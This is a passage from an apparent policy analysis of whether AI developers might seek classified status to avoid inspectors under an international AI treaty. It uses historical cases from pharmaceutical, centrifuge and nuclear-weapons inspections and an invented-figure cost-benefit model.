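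Chinese developers could also lose a lot by doing classified work. DeepSeek and Alibaba built their international reputations in AI largely by publishing papers and releasing models that anyone could download. They could not release a classified model, and foreign customers might not trust a supplier known for secret military work. The Chinese government also has a reason to keep models open, because foreign programmers who build on them give China influence over the technology. It might therefore refuse to classify a flagship model even if the developer asked.

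This reply is strong for a company that plans to release the model, but much weaker for one that keeps its best model for internal use and publishes an older one, or that trains a model for the state. The Manus case also suggests that Beijing will give up foreign business when it considers a technology strategic. The costs of secrecy probably deter some Chinese developers, but less reliably than they deter American ones, and a foreign government could hardly measure the difference.

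Negotiators who wanted equal protection would therefore have to write it into the treaty. They could adopt the British ban on closing a room for commercial reasons and limit how many chips each country may keep in excluded sites. This limit would restrict a Chinese developer as much as an American one, however many foreign engineers each employed.

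## What companies in other industries did when inspectors came

No AI company has yet had to choose between accepting international inspection and taking on the burdens of secrecy. But some older industries have faced intrusive inspectors while working close to government secrets, so if companies commonly use secrecy to escape inspection, we should see some sign of it in those industries. The most useful cases are drug companies, uranium enrichment plants and nuclear weapons plants. None is known to have used secrecy this way, but they show what companies did instead and how much governments decided for them.

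### Drug companies and the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 but has no inspectors. In January 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would add annual declarations of relevant sites, visits to those sites, and challenge inspections of suspected violators. This worried drug companies because the equipment that grows microbes for vaccines can also grow anthrax. They also had valuable secrets to protect. *Strengthening the BWC* (Tucker 1998) cites a valuation of more than $1 billion for the DNA sequences in a single engineered microbe that makes human insulin.

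In February 1994 Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana under an agreement between Russia, Britain and the United States. The State Department handled the visit badly, and the American drug industry became warier of inspections.

The industry was willing to accept some inspections, however. In May 1996 its main trade association, PhRMA, endorsed the convention's goals and accepted challenge inspections, provided that three-quarters of the protocol's governing council voted for each one and the inspected company had the final say on what was proprietary. PhRMA rejected routine visits. In August 2000 Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, a group of industry representatives and members of the Federation of American Scientists, published *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*. By then the industry also supported annual declarations, but it wanted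 American law to let site managers, rather than officials, decide what inspectors could see.

That power would have been better for a company than a security exclusion, because the company could have withheld its trade secrets without needing a clearance, a government contract or an official's agreement.

There is no published evidence that any drug company sought classified status to avoid the protocol, although one could perhaps have tried. Rosenberg writes in *Allergic Reaction* that the United States insisted on loopholes that limited which biodefence facilities governments would have to declare. A biodefence contract might therefore have helped keep a site from being declared. But the final draft exempted most pharmaceutical plants from declaration, so few companies would have needed such a contract.

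On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft biological weapons protocol. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk without improving the ability to verify compliance. He denied that lobbying by the drug industry had decided the matter, according to USINFO's *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). NTI reports that the chairman of the talks saw no point in continuing without a country that had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries.

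Mahley had an obvious reason to play down the lobbying, but he was probably right that it was not decisive. Tucker reports that the Departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce had long wanted a less intrusive protocol, partly to protect biodefence and other military programmes. The Pentagon and the CIA also had secret biodefence research that inspectors might have exposed. Rosenberg, who was campaigning for the protocol, argues that officials encouraged the industry's objections and used them to cover for their own.

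The industry's influence was less direct. Companies lobbied for tight limits on inspectors, which helped to weaken the inspectors' powers, and officials then cited that weakness as a reason to reject the protocol and, with it, any inspections. In June 2001 Owen Sheaks, an assistant secretary of state, warned Congress that violators could use managed access to hide incriminating evidence, according to *US Jeopardises BWC Protocol* (Rissanen, 2001).

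It is unclear whether inspections would have exposed trade secrets. American trials in 1995 and 1996 found that companies would lose information, while British trials found that managed access could offset the problem, according to BWPP's online forum *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* (2011). In the same forum, the arms control researcher Amy Smithson reported that a group of senior scientists from the American drug industry thought skilled inspectors could tell a legitimate plant from a disguised weapons plant without compromising trade secrets. They gave the 2001 draft a "D", partly because it provided too few inspectors and too short a site tour. These scientists were used to the Food and Drug Administration, whose inspectors can arrive unannounced and examine any part of a plant.

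The American chemical industry, by contrast, cooperated with the government. From 1978 the government invited the industry's trade association to advise on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the association helped to shape the rules on managed access. It then gave the treaty its "unqualified support", which Tucker considers crucial to winning the Senate's consent. International inspectors have been visiting chemical plants since the treaty took effect in 1997. An American law of 1998 lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, but there seems to be no public case of a chemical company taking on secret work to benefit from that power.

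The chemical industry provides better evidence of whether companies would game inspections, because inspectors actually visited its plants. The drug companies never faced an inspector with a legal right to enter, so their restraint is little evidence of what they would have done under a working protocol. But AI developers have more in common with drug companies. A model's weights, like an engineered microbe, are very expensive to create and easy to copy, whereas a maker of bulk chemicals usually has less to lose from a visit. AI developers would therefore probably lobby hard while the treaty was being drafted. If they won control over access, they would not need classified status.

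### Inspectors in secret centrifuge plants

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas to increase the share of the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Plants link many centrifuges in cascades. The same machines can make fuel for power stations or, if the operator keeps enriching the uranium, material for bombs. Governments therefore want inspectors to check what a plant makes, but they also keep the centrifuge's design secret because anyone who learned it could build a plant elsewhere.

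These aims conflicted for years. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker 2017) reports that disputes over matters such as inspectors' access to sensitive areas delayed a standard approach for more than a decade. In November 1980 the six countries with the technology (Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany) began working on the problem with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate.

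After two and a half years they settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the cascade halls, which Menzel describes in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*. Inspectors do much of their work outside the halls, where they weigh cylinders of uranium and take samples. A few times a year they can ask to enter the halls at about two hours' notice. Inside, they follow an agreed route and look for changes to the pipework that might mean the plant is making bomb material.

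The project also recommended a simple radiation test inside the halls, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*. The test gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the uranium in a pipe is within the permitted range of enrichment. The inspector doesn't need to know how the centrifuges work, so the operator can't easily refuse the test on grounds of secrecy.

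Walker found that even Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which ran their enrichment programme jointly, struggled to agree on a common position in the negotiations. By late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with inspectors for the plant at Almelo. West Germany and Japan also disagreed with the United States about whether inspectors should look for undeclared material at all. The participants agreed on what inspectors would do in the halls without settling that question. All six governments, including two with nuclear weapons, committed to the approach for their present and future centrifuge plants.

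Governments had classified the centrifuge designs long before the project, and the companies that ran the plants could not have opted out of secrecy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also required the four countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of their nuclear material. The project is therefore no evidence about whether companies seek secrecy to avoid inspectors, but it does show that a secret plant can admit them. If an AI treaty worked this way, secrecy would shield almost nothing from inspection, and a company would have almost nothing to gain from using it to avoid inspectors.

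The method would be harder to apply to AI. An inspector can measure uranium's enrichment without seeing the centrifuge's design, and can likewise count chips or measure the speed of the links between them. To find out whether a job is a forbidden training run, however, the inspector may need to see the code and data, which are what the company wants to protect. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly optimistic that privacy-preserving checks built into chips could reduce this to a problem that states managed in the nuclear case. Someone would have to develop those checks first. The centrifuge states took two and a half years to agree on their approach, and AI hardware could change a good deal in that time.

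### Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats is the case where secrecy came closest to sheltering a company from inspectors. The factory, near Denver, made plutonium cores for American nuclear weapons from 1952 to 1989. The federal government owned it and hired Dow Chemical to run it until 1975, when Rockwell International took over. The Atomic Energy Commission, and later the Department of Energy, ordered the weapons parts and also supervised the plant's safety.

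This arrangement kept the public badly informed. After a large fire at Rocky Flats in 1969, independent scientists had to test soil outside the fence to show that plutonium had escaped. When Congress passed a hazardous waste law in 1976, the Department of Energy argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted its weapons plants. A federal court in Tennessee disagreed in 1984, in a case about the Oak Ridge weapons plant. Two years later the department signed an agreement that gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Colorado's health department a role in regulating waste at Rocky Flats.

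On 6 June 1989 dozens of FBI and EPA agents raided the plant. Their search warrant application quoted a 1986 internal Department of Energy memo that described some of the plant's waste facilities as "patently illegal". The agents also alleged in the application that Rockwell had secretly burned waste at night, but this was not among the crimes to which the company later pleaded guilty.

Outside environmental regulators had a formal role at the plant for about three years before the FBI raid. Until they gained that role, the main obstacle was the department's claim that it could regulate itself. Secrecy made that claim easier to defend, since outsiders needed permission to enter and could not easily check what officials told them. Even after regulators gained a role, they depended heavily on what the plant's managers reported.

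Rockwell bore only a small part of the cost. In 1992 it pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine, less than the bonuses it had earned for running the plant. It had already lost the contract. Taxpayers paid about $7 billion for a clean-up that ended in 2005. In 2016 Dow and Rockwell settled a lawsuit by the plant's neighbours for $375 million, which the government paid because it had promised to indemnify its contractors.

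The government chose the secrecy and self-regulation, but Rockwell agreed to run the plant on those terms and continued production while breaking the law. In September 1989 Rockwell sued the department, arguing that it could not fulfil its contract without violating environmental rules. Nothing suggests that Rockwell or Dow took the work to avoid environmental inspectors, so this was not gaming, but it shows that a contractor can benefit from secrecy it did not ask for.

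An AI company could expect similar treatment if it trained a model for the government at a government site, under a contract that reimbursed its costs and protected it from lawsuits. C would then be low. A company that put a small classified project in its own commercial data centre could not count on those terms. AI inspectors might also have less time to find evidence. The raid came thirteen years after the hazardous waste law, and investigators could still find contaminated soil. A forbidden training run might last only a few months, after which the company could delete the records and move the model. American regulators could also rely on American courts and the FBI, which might not help a foreign inspector.

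### Cases that would never become public

The lack of a known case of a company using classified work to escape inspection is weak evidence that companies don't do it, because a successful case would leave little public trace. The contract might be classified, and the official who excluded the inspectors would have recorded a security reason, quite possibly a true one. The company's executives would have no need to write down that they had wanted the contract to keep inspectors out.

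Finding no cases of companies successfully using secrecy to avoid inspectors would be unsurprising even if there had been several. As an invented example, suppose five companies had done so, and each had an independent one in ten chance of being found out. The chance that the public would know of none of them is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

Baker writes that IAEA inspections concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and governments greatly strengthened the system after Iraq's programme came to light. Until then, anyone who judged the system by the violations it had caught would have overestimated how well it worked. But those cases involved governments hiding whole facilities, which is a bigger undertaking than a company misusing a contract that its government already knows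 about.

Companies that considered secrecy and rejected it because of its burdens would be almost as hard to find. The firms that told MITRE why they avoided defence work had no international inspectors to escape, so they could not say whether escaping inspection would have made the burdens worthwhile. So the historical record can't show how often those burdens have deterred companies from using secrecy to avoid inspection, either.

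Under a future AI treaty, researchers could look for indirect signs of evasion, such as a rush of classified contracts in the months before inspections began, especially among companies with the most to hide. But such a rush might only reflect the military's growing demand for AI. Eight companies signed up for the Pentagon's classified networks in May 2026, when no treaty was imminent.

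## Weighing the costs against the gain from escaping inspection

A company that was thinking of using secrecy to keep inspectors out would compare all these costs with what it stood to gain. The rough inequality given at the start, p × s × L > C, put every cost into one term. But a company pays some of the costs even if officials turn it down, and others only if they agree. A more exact version separates the two. Gaming pays when

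p × (G − L) > E

G and E are new, and L has changed its meaning:

- p is still the chance that officials both grant classified status and keep inspectors away.
- G is what the company gains by escaping inspection. It depends on how much of the company's computing inspectors can no longer reach.
- L is what the company goes on losing once its work is classified. It includes lost sales, the work of foreign engineers who have to leave the project, and the running cost of security, less whatever the government reimburses.
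- E is the cost of trying. The company pays for lawyers, a bid, some building work and the salaries of people waiting for clearances, and it loses that money if officials refuse.

G, L and E should all cover the same period, such as the first five years of a treaty.

As before, only extra costs count, so L and E may both be close to zero for a contractor that already does genuine secret work. If the classified contract earns a profit, L is negative, and the company would want the contract even without inspections.

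The formula leaves out the risk that officials could grant the status, start the contract and then refuse to exclude inspectors, or exclude them and reverse the decision two years later. If the chance of this is q, the company's expected loss grows by up to q × L. That is a small sum for one hall, but a company that had classified everything would be in serious trouble, because it could give up its clearance but could not easily win back its customers and foreign engineers.

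### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that escaping inspection across all of a company's computing would be worth $10 billion to it, and that classifying all of its work would lose it $20 billion. Both amounts scale with the share of computing that is classified, so classifying a hall with 2 per cent of the computing would lose the company $0.4 billion. Officials agree to one request in five, so p is 0.2, and trying costs $0.3 billion. The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

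| What the company classifies | Computing shielded | G | L | G − L | Expected result after paying E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 10 | 20 | −10 | A loss at any p |
| One hall, and the exclusion covers only that hall | 2% | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | A loss at any p |
| The same hall, and the exclusion covers the whole campus | 50% | 5 | 0.4 | 4.6 | A gain of 0.62 |

In the first two cases, the company would lose money even if officials were certain to agree and trying cost nothing. In the third, a 0.2 chance of gaining $4.6 billion is worth $0.92 billion, and subtracting the $0.3 billion cost of trying leaves an expected gain of $0.62 billion. The third case has the same costs as the second and differs only in where the boundary lies.

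If s is the shielded share, G is 10s, and the company breaks even when 0.2 × (10s − 0.4) = 0.3, which gives s = 0.19. A hall with 2 per cent of the company's computing therefore has to shield about 19 per cent of the company's total before the company gains from gaming inspection. If a campus of four equal buildings held all the company's chips, closing one building to inspectors would be enough.

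The third result would not change much if officials were reluctant. If they agreed to only one request in ten, the company would still expect to gain $0.16 billion, and it would stop trying only if p fell below about 6.5 per cent. But officials would probably be more willing to close a hall than a campus, so a company might do best to ask for something in between.

Suppose that the company sells little to the public, so that classifying everything would lose it only $5 billion. G − L for the whole company rises from −$10 billion to $5 billion, and the expected gain is 0.2 × 5 − 0.3, or $0.7 billion. This is slightly more than the $0.68 billion that the campus would now bring in. Classifying everything would also be easier to defend, because all the work that inspectors could not see really would be secret.

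The weakest assumption here is that losses shrink in proportion to the share of computing that is classified. Classifying a hall that runs a finished model for the Pentagon removes no product from the market, so the company may lose far less than 2 per cent of what it would lose if all its work were classified. If the same hall trained the company's flagship model, classifying it could cost nearly as much as classifying everything.

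### How the invented losses compare with real revenue

A $20 billion loss from classifying everything looks plausible for a leading developer, and may be too low. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the three months to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. At that rate, $20 billion is less than four months of sales.

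Profit is a better measure than sales, because a company that sells less should also spend less on computing. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit was about $2.6 billion for the quarter, a margin of 15 per cent, so $20 billion would be about two years of profit at that rate. But Anthropic could not cut its computing bill as quickly as its sales might fall. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that many of its customers pay by usage and could leave at any time, while its own computing contracts run for years and require minimum payments even for capacity it does not use. If the company stopped selling its newest models, it would still owe most of the money due under those contracts.

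A company that has classified its best model is in roughly the same position as one with a weak product on the market, and OpenAI's revenue gives some idea of what that costs. It was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that this was about 20 per cent below the company's expectations, or a shortfall of about $12.5 billion a year, partly because customers disliked its latest model. The Journal relied on anonymous sources, and the model explains only part of the shortfall. But OpenAI was still selling its newest model, and a company that had classified its own could lose more because it would have nothing new to sell.

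Withdrawing a model briefly seems to do much less harm. Anthropic disabled its two newest models in June because of the Commerce Department's export restrictions, but its revenue for that quarter grew by about 144 per cent. Customers had the older models and could hope to get the new ones back within weeks, but they could not expect a classified flagship model to return that soon.

### What escaping inspection is worth

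The gain from escaping inspection, G, could range from a few million dollars to a large part of a company's value, depending on what inspectors are there to do.

Routine reporting is the least expensive kind of inspection for a company. If the declarations and chip records in Daley's proposal kept fifty people busy, each costing $500,000 a year, the company would spend $125 million over five years. Shielding half its computing from inspection might save half of that, which is far less than the $0.4 billion it would lose by classifying a hall in the example. A sensible company would therefore not take on secret work just to avoid routine reporting.

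Inspection is a greater burden on a company when it could reveal trade secrets. Baker and colleagues explain that much of the work of verification is the same whatever the rule, because inspectors have to identify which models, data and code a developer used before they can test them. These are what a developer most wants to protect. Baker and colleagues describe ways to check them confidentially, such as using devices that both sides have vetted to compare the traffic between chips with what the company declared.

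Many of these devices have yet to be built or properly tested. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need much less preparation, so an early treaty would probably rely heavily on these methods and on visits. Inspectors and interviewers remember what they learn, whereas a well-designed device releases only a yes or no. G would therefore probably be highest in a treaty's first years and fall as the devices improved.

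A disclosure by Anthropic gives some evidence of what outsiders would pay to copy a leading model. The company told investors that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its policies or terms of service. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. According to Fried, some outside experts believe that much of it came from distillation, sending a model an enormous number of questions to train another model on the answers. If they are right, competitors already spend large sums on an imperfect copy, and the weights themselves would be worth a lot more to them. Competitors would also be able to learn a good deal without an inspector's help, so inspection would not be responsible for everything a developer stands to lose.

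Some developers may mind inspection less than this suggests, at least if they choose the inspectors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a commitment to have evaluators embedded in the company even if its competitors don't. Such evaluators would be very different from officials of a rival government, but the commitment suggests that some companies care more about who inspects them than about being inspected.

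### Escaping a cap on training

G is largest when inspectors enforce a limit on the computing a company may use for training. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the strictest version, which builds on the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Any chips whose use inspectors could not be sure of would be switched off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. As a last resort, inspectors could have the whole facility shut down.

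A company could lose billions of dollars this way. Nolan puts Anthropic's spending commitments at about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. If a treaty led the company to waste 2 per cent of that, it would lose about $18 billion. It could reduce the waste by using the chips to run its existing models, which a cap on training would still allow, and by cancelling some contracts. For instance, payments under Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceX could reach $3.1 billion a month, but either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice.

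A cap could also threaten a company's plans for growth. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's business plan centres on using AI to speed up its own research, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. A company that believes this could gain a large part of its market value by escaping a cap, and Anthropic's market value is well over a trillion dollars. With the first set of invented figures, classifying the whole company starts to pay once escaping inspection is worth more than $21.5 billion, which is less than 2 per cent of Anthropic's value.

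The gain from escaping inspection is limited because a company could not openly sell a dramatically better model that it had trained illegally. Customers and inspectors would notice that the model was too good for the computing the company had declared, so the company would have to keep it for internal use. It could still sell a modestly better model by passing off the improvement as the result of better methods.

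The other is that a cap would hold back competitors too. A company that trusted the treaty would not need to break the limit to keep up. But this trust may be fragile. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warned investors that tighter regulation in Western countries could let competitors elsewhere innovate and grow faster. If American developers suspected that Chinese ones were training behind a security exclusion, escaping the cap would be worth more to them, and the same would be true of Chinese developers who suspected American ones.

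### A consumer developer, a defence developer and a cloud provider

Under the same treaty, some companies would be more tempted than others to use secrecy to escape inspection, because they sell different things and already do different amounts of secret work.

OpenAI is the best-known consumer developer, though it also sells to businesses. Its revenue rose by nearly 50 per cent to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Much of this comes from subscriptions, and advertising is growing quickly. Both require hundreds of millions of people to use its models, so classifying the whole company would destroy the business. For such a company, the costs of secrecy rule out everything except a small classified hall that shields a much larger site from inspection.

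Such a company would hardly need the defence revenue. In March, Anthropic's finance chief estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue were at risk from its Defense Department work alone, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Its total revenue in the first nine months of the year was about $33 billion, so the defence work was a few per cent of its business at most. If a commercial developer of this size fought hard for a small, unprofitable secret contract just before inspections began, officials would have reason to question its motives.

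A defence-focused developer would lose much less by becoming fully classified, but probably more than its reputation implies. Palantir, which builds data analysis software for armies and intelligence agencies, had revenue of $2.31 billion in the third quarter, according to Dina (2026), in *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir Q3 2026* (2026) reports that $984 million of this came from American commercial customers. Going wholly secret would therefore put more than 40 per cent of Palantir's revenue at risk.

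Palantir would also have little to hide from an AI inspector, because it mostly builds its products around models that other companies have trained. It could not easily start training its own frontier models either, because the revenue it expects for all of 2026, about $8.5 billion, would not cover three months of Anthropic's payments to SpaceX at their planned peak. A defence developer of this size could afford a forbidden frontier run only if investors or the government paid for it. So inspectors tend to have the least reason to visit the type of company that secrecy deters least, unless a government is backing it.

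Cloud providers are more worrying because one more secret job would add little to their costs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own the buildings, employ the technicians and already do classified work. If L falls to $0.1 billion and E to $0.05 billion in the worked example, the break-even share drops from 19 per cent to 3.5 per cent. A provider's campus may also hold several developers' training runs, so a single exclusion from inspection could shield all of them.

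A cloud provider has fewer AI secrets to protect in such a campus than its tenants do, but it could charge them for the protection. A developer that wanted privacy would pay higher rent for space in the building with the classified hall and would never need a clearance. The provider may also have a direct financial interest in the tenant. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all investors in Anthropic, and nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their cloud marketplaces. When the provider bears the costs of secrecy and the tenant gets most of the benefit, the tenant's costs alone will not show whether using secrecy to escape inspection is worthwhile.

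SpaceX doesn't fit into any one of these groups, because it launches military satellites, trains frontier models through xAI and rents computing to Anthropic. There is no sign that it has planned to use secrecy to escape inspection. But the claim that secrecy is too burdensome is least convincing for a company like this, which could extend its secret work with unusually little added burden and would have an unusually large amount of computing to shield.

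### Cheaper ways to resist inspection

A company would take on secret work to avoid inspection only if it expected the gain to exceed the costs and preferred secrecy to other ways of keeping inspectors away. Some of these other ways are much cheaper.

Lobbying is the obvious one, as the drug companies found in the 1990s. The large American technology companies each report spending between a few million and a few tens of millions of dollars a year on federal lobbying. In the invented example, suppose a company spent $50 million trying to remove intrusive inspections from a treaty. Success would be worth the full $10 billion because it would protect all the company's computing without requiring cleared staff or losing sales. Lobbying would be a better bet than the classified hall if its chance of success were above about 7 per cent.

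Lobbying for a weaker treaty has a drawback for a company that wants an advantage over its competitors, because a weaker treaty protects them too. Lobbying is most useful before governments sign, so a company could lobby first and turn to secrecy only if it lost.

American companies could also go to court. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors needed a warrant to search the private areas of a business that had refused them entry. The 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets officials seek a warrant when a plant's owner does not consent. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the court held that the government may have to compensate a company for disclosing trade secrets it had promised to keep confidential.

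Neither decision would let an AI company refuse inspection for good. But a training run may last only a few months, and a lawsuit could easily take that long. Litigation would cost a frontier developer little by its standards. It would be public, though, and an inspectorate might treat a company that fought every warrant as a suspect.

A company loses least by accepting the inspectors and claiming confidentiality under managed access. Baker and colleagues recommend building similar protection into the equipment. Among other safeguards, they would require several parties to approve any enforcement action. An honest company might avoid most of its expected losses this way.

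Confidentiality rules that protect trade secrets would greatly weaken the case for gaming. In the example, the hall that shields half the company's computing would lose money if escaping inspection were worth less than $3.8 billion in total. If the rules protected enough secrets to reduce that value from $10 billion to $2 billion, G for the campus would be $1 billion, and the company would expect to lose $0.18 billion by trying. Negotiators may therefore prevent more gaming by protecting trade secrets well than by making classified status harder to get.

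That would not discourage a company that wanted to carry out a forbidden run. Its other option is to hide the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably spot data centres using more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. They also cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, which imply that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner.

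Whether hiding chips is easier than using secrecy to avoid inspection depends on the cap. The 5,000 H100s that could reach the 10²⁴ limit in under a week might fit in a building that satellites would overlook, so a company that wanted to break such a low limit would hardly need an agency's protection. If the limit were a hundred times higher, a cluster that small could not reach it quickly, and a large cluster with an official reason for being closed would be much more attractive. A hidden cluster is also illegal from the first day, and a whistleblower could expose it, whereas the managers of a classified site can truthfully say that the government approved it.

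If companies choose these alternatives, few of them will seek classified status to avoid inspection. But this would help inspectors little if lobbying had already removed their right to enter, and it would not prove that the burdens of secrecy had deterred anyone.

### What the government would gain

The government has its own reasons to want a site closed to inspectors, separate from the company's gains and losses. It may be protecting intelligence work, a military advantage or knowledge of weaknesses in its own codes, and these matter just as much to it whether the company makes or loses money on the contract.

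A government may also fear that it is the only one obeying the treaty. Baker and colleagues point out that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they can't trust others to do the same, because limiting it alone could put them at a disadvantage. Such a government might want a hidden training run as insurance, even if it would have preferred a treaty that everyone obeyed.

The government could then pay for such a run. In the worked example, classifying the whole company was never worthwhile because G was $10 billion and L was $20 billion. If the government wanted the run, p would be close to 1, and a payment of a little over $10.3 billion would leave the company better off. That is about 1 per cent of what the United States spends on defence in a year. The payment would remove the deterrent without reducing the burdens of secrecy.

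Officials can also act against a company's wishes. In its prospectus, as described in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), Anthropic cites the President's order to federal agencies and the export restrictions as examples of government actions that could damage its business, and warns that measures like the restrictions could come again. Officials took both actions despite the likely cost to one of the country's most valuable companies. They would be even less likely to worry about a supplier's losses if they could replace that supplier, as the Pentagon has largely done with Anthropic.

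The government shares some of a company's losses. If it classified a flagship model, American developers would lose foreign customers to Chinese ones, and the Treasury would lose tax revenue. Officials who wanted the country to lead in commercial AI might well refuse to classify the model. But the losses would be slight if the government closed a mixed site to inspectors while the company kept its foreign staff and went on selling its models. These losses therefore give officials little reason to keep an exclusion narrow, and the treaty partner's likely response gives them a stronger one.
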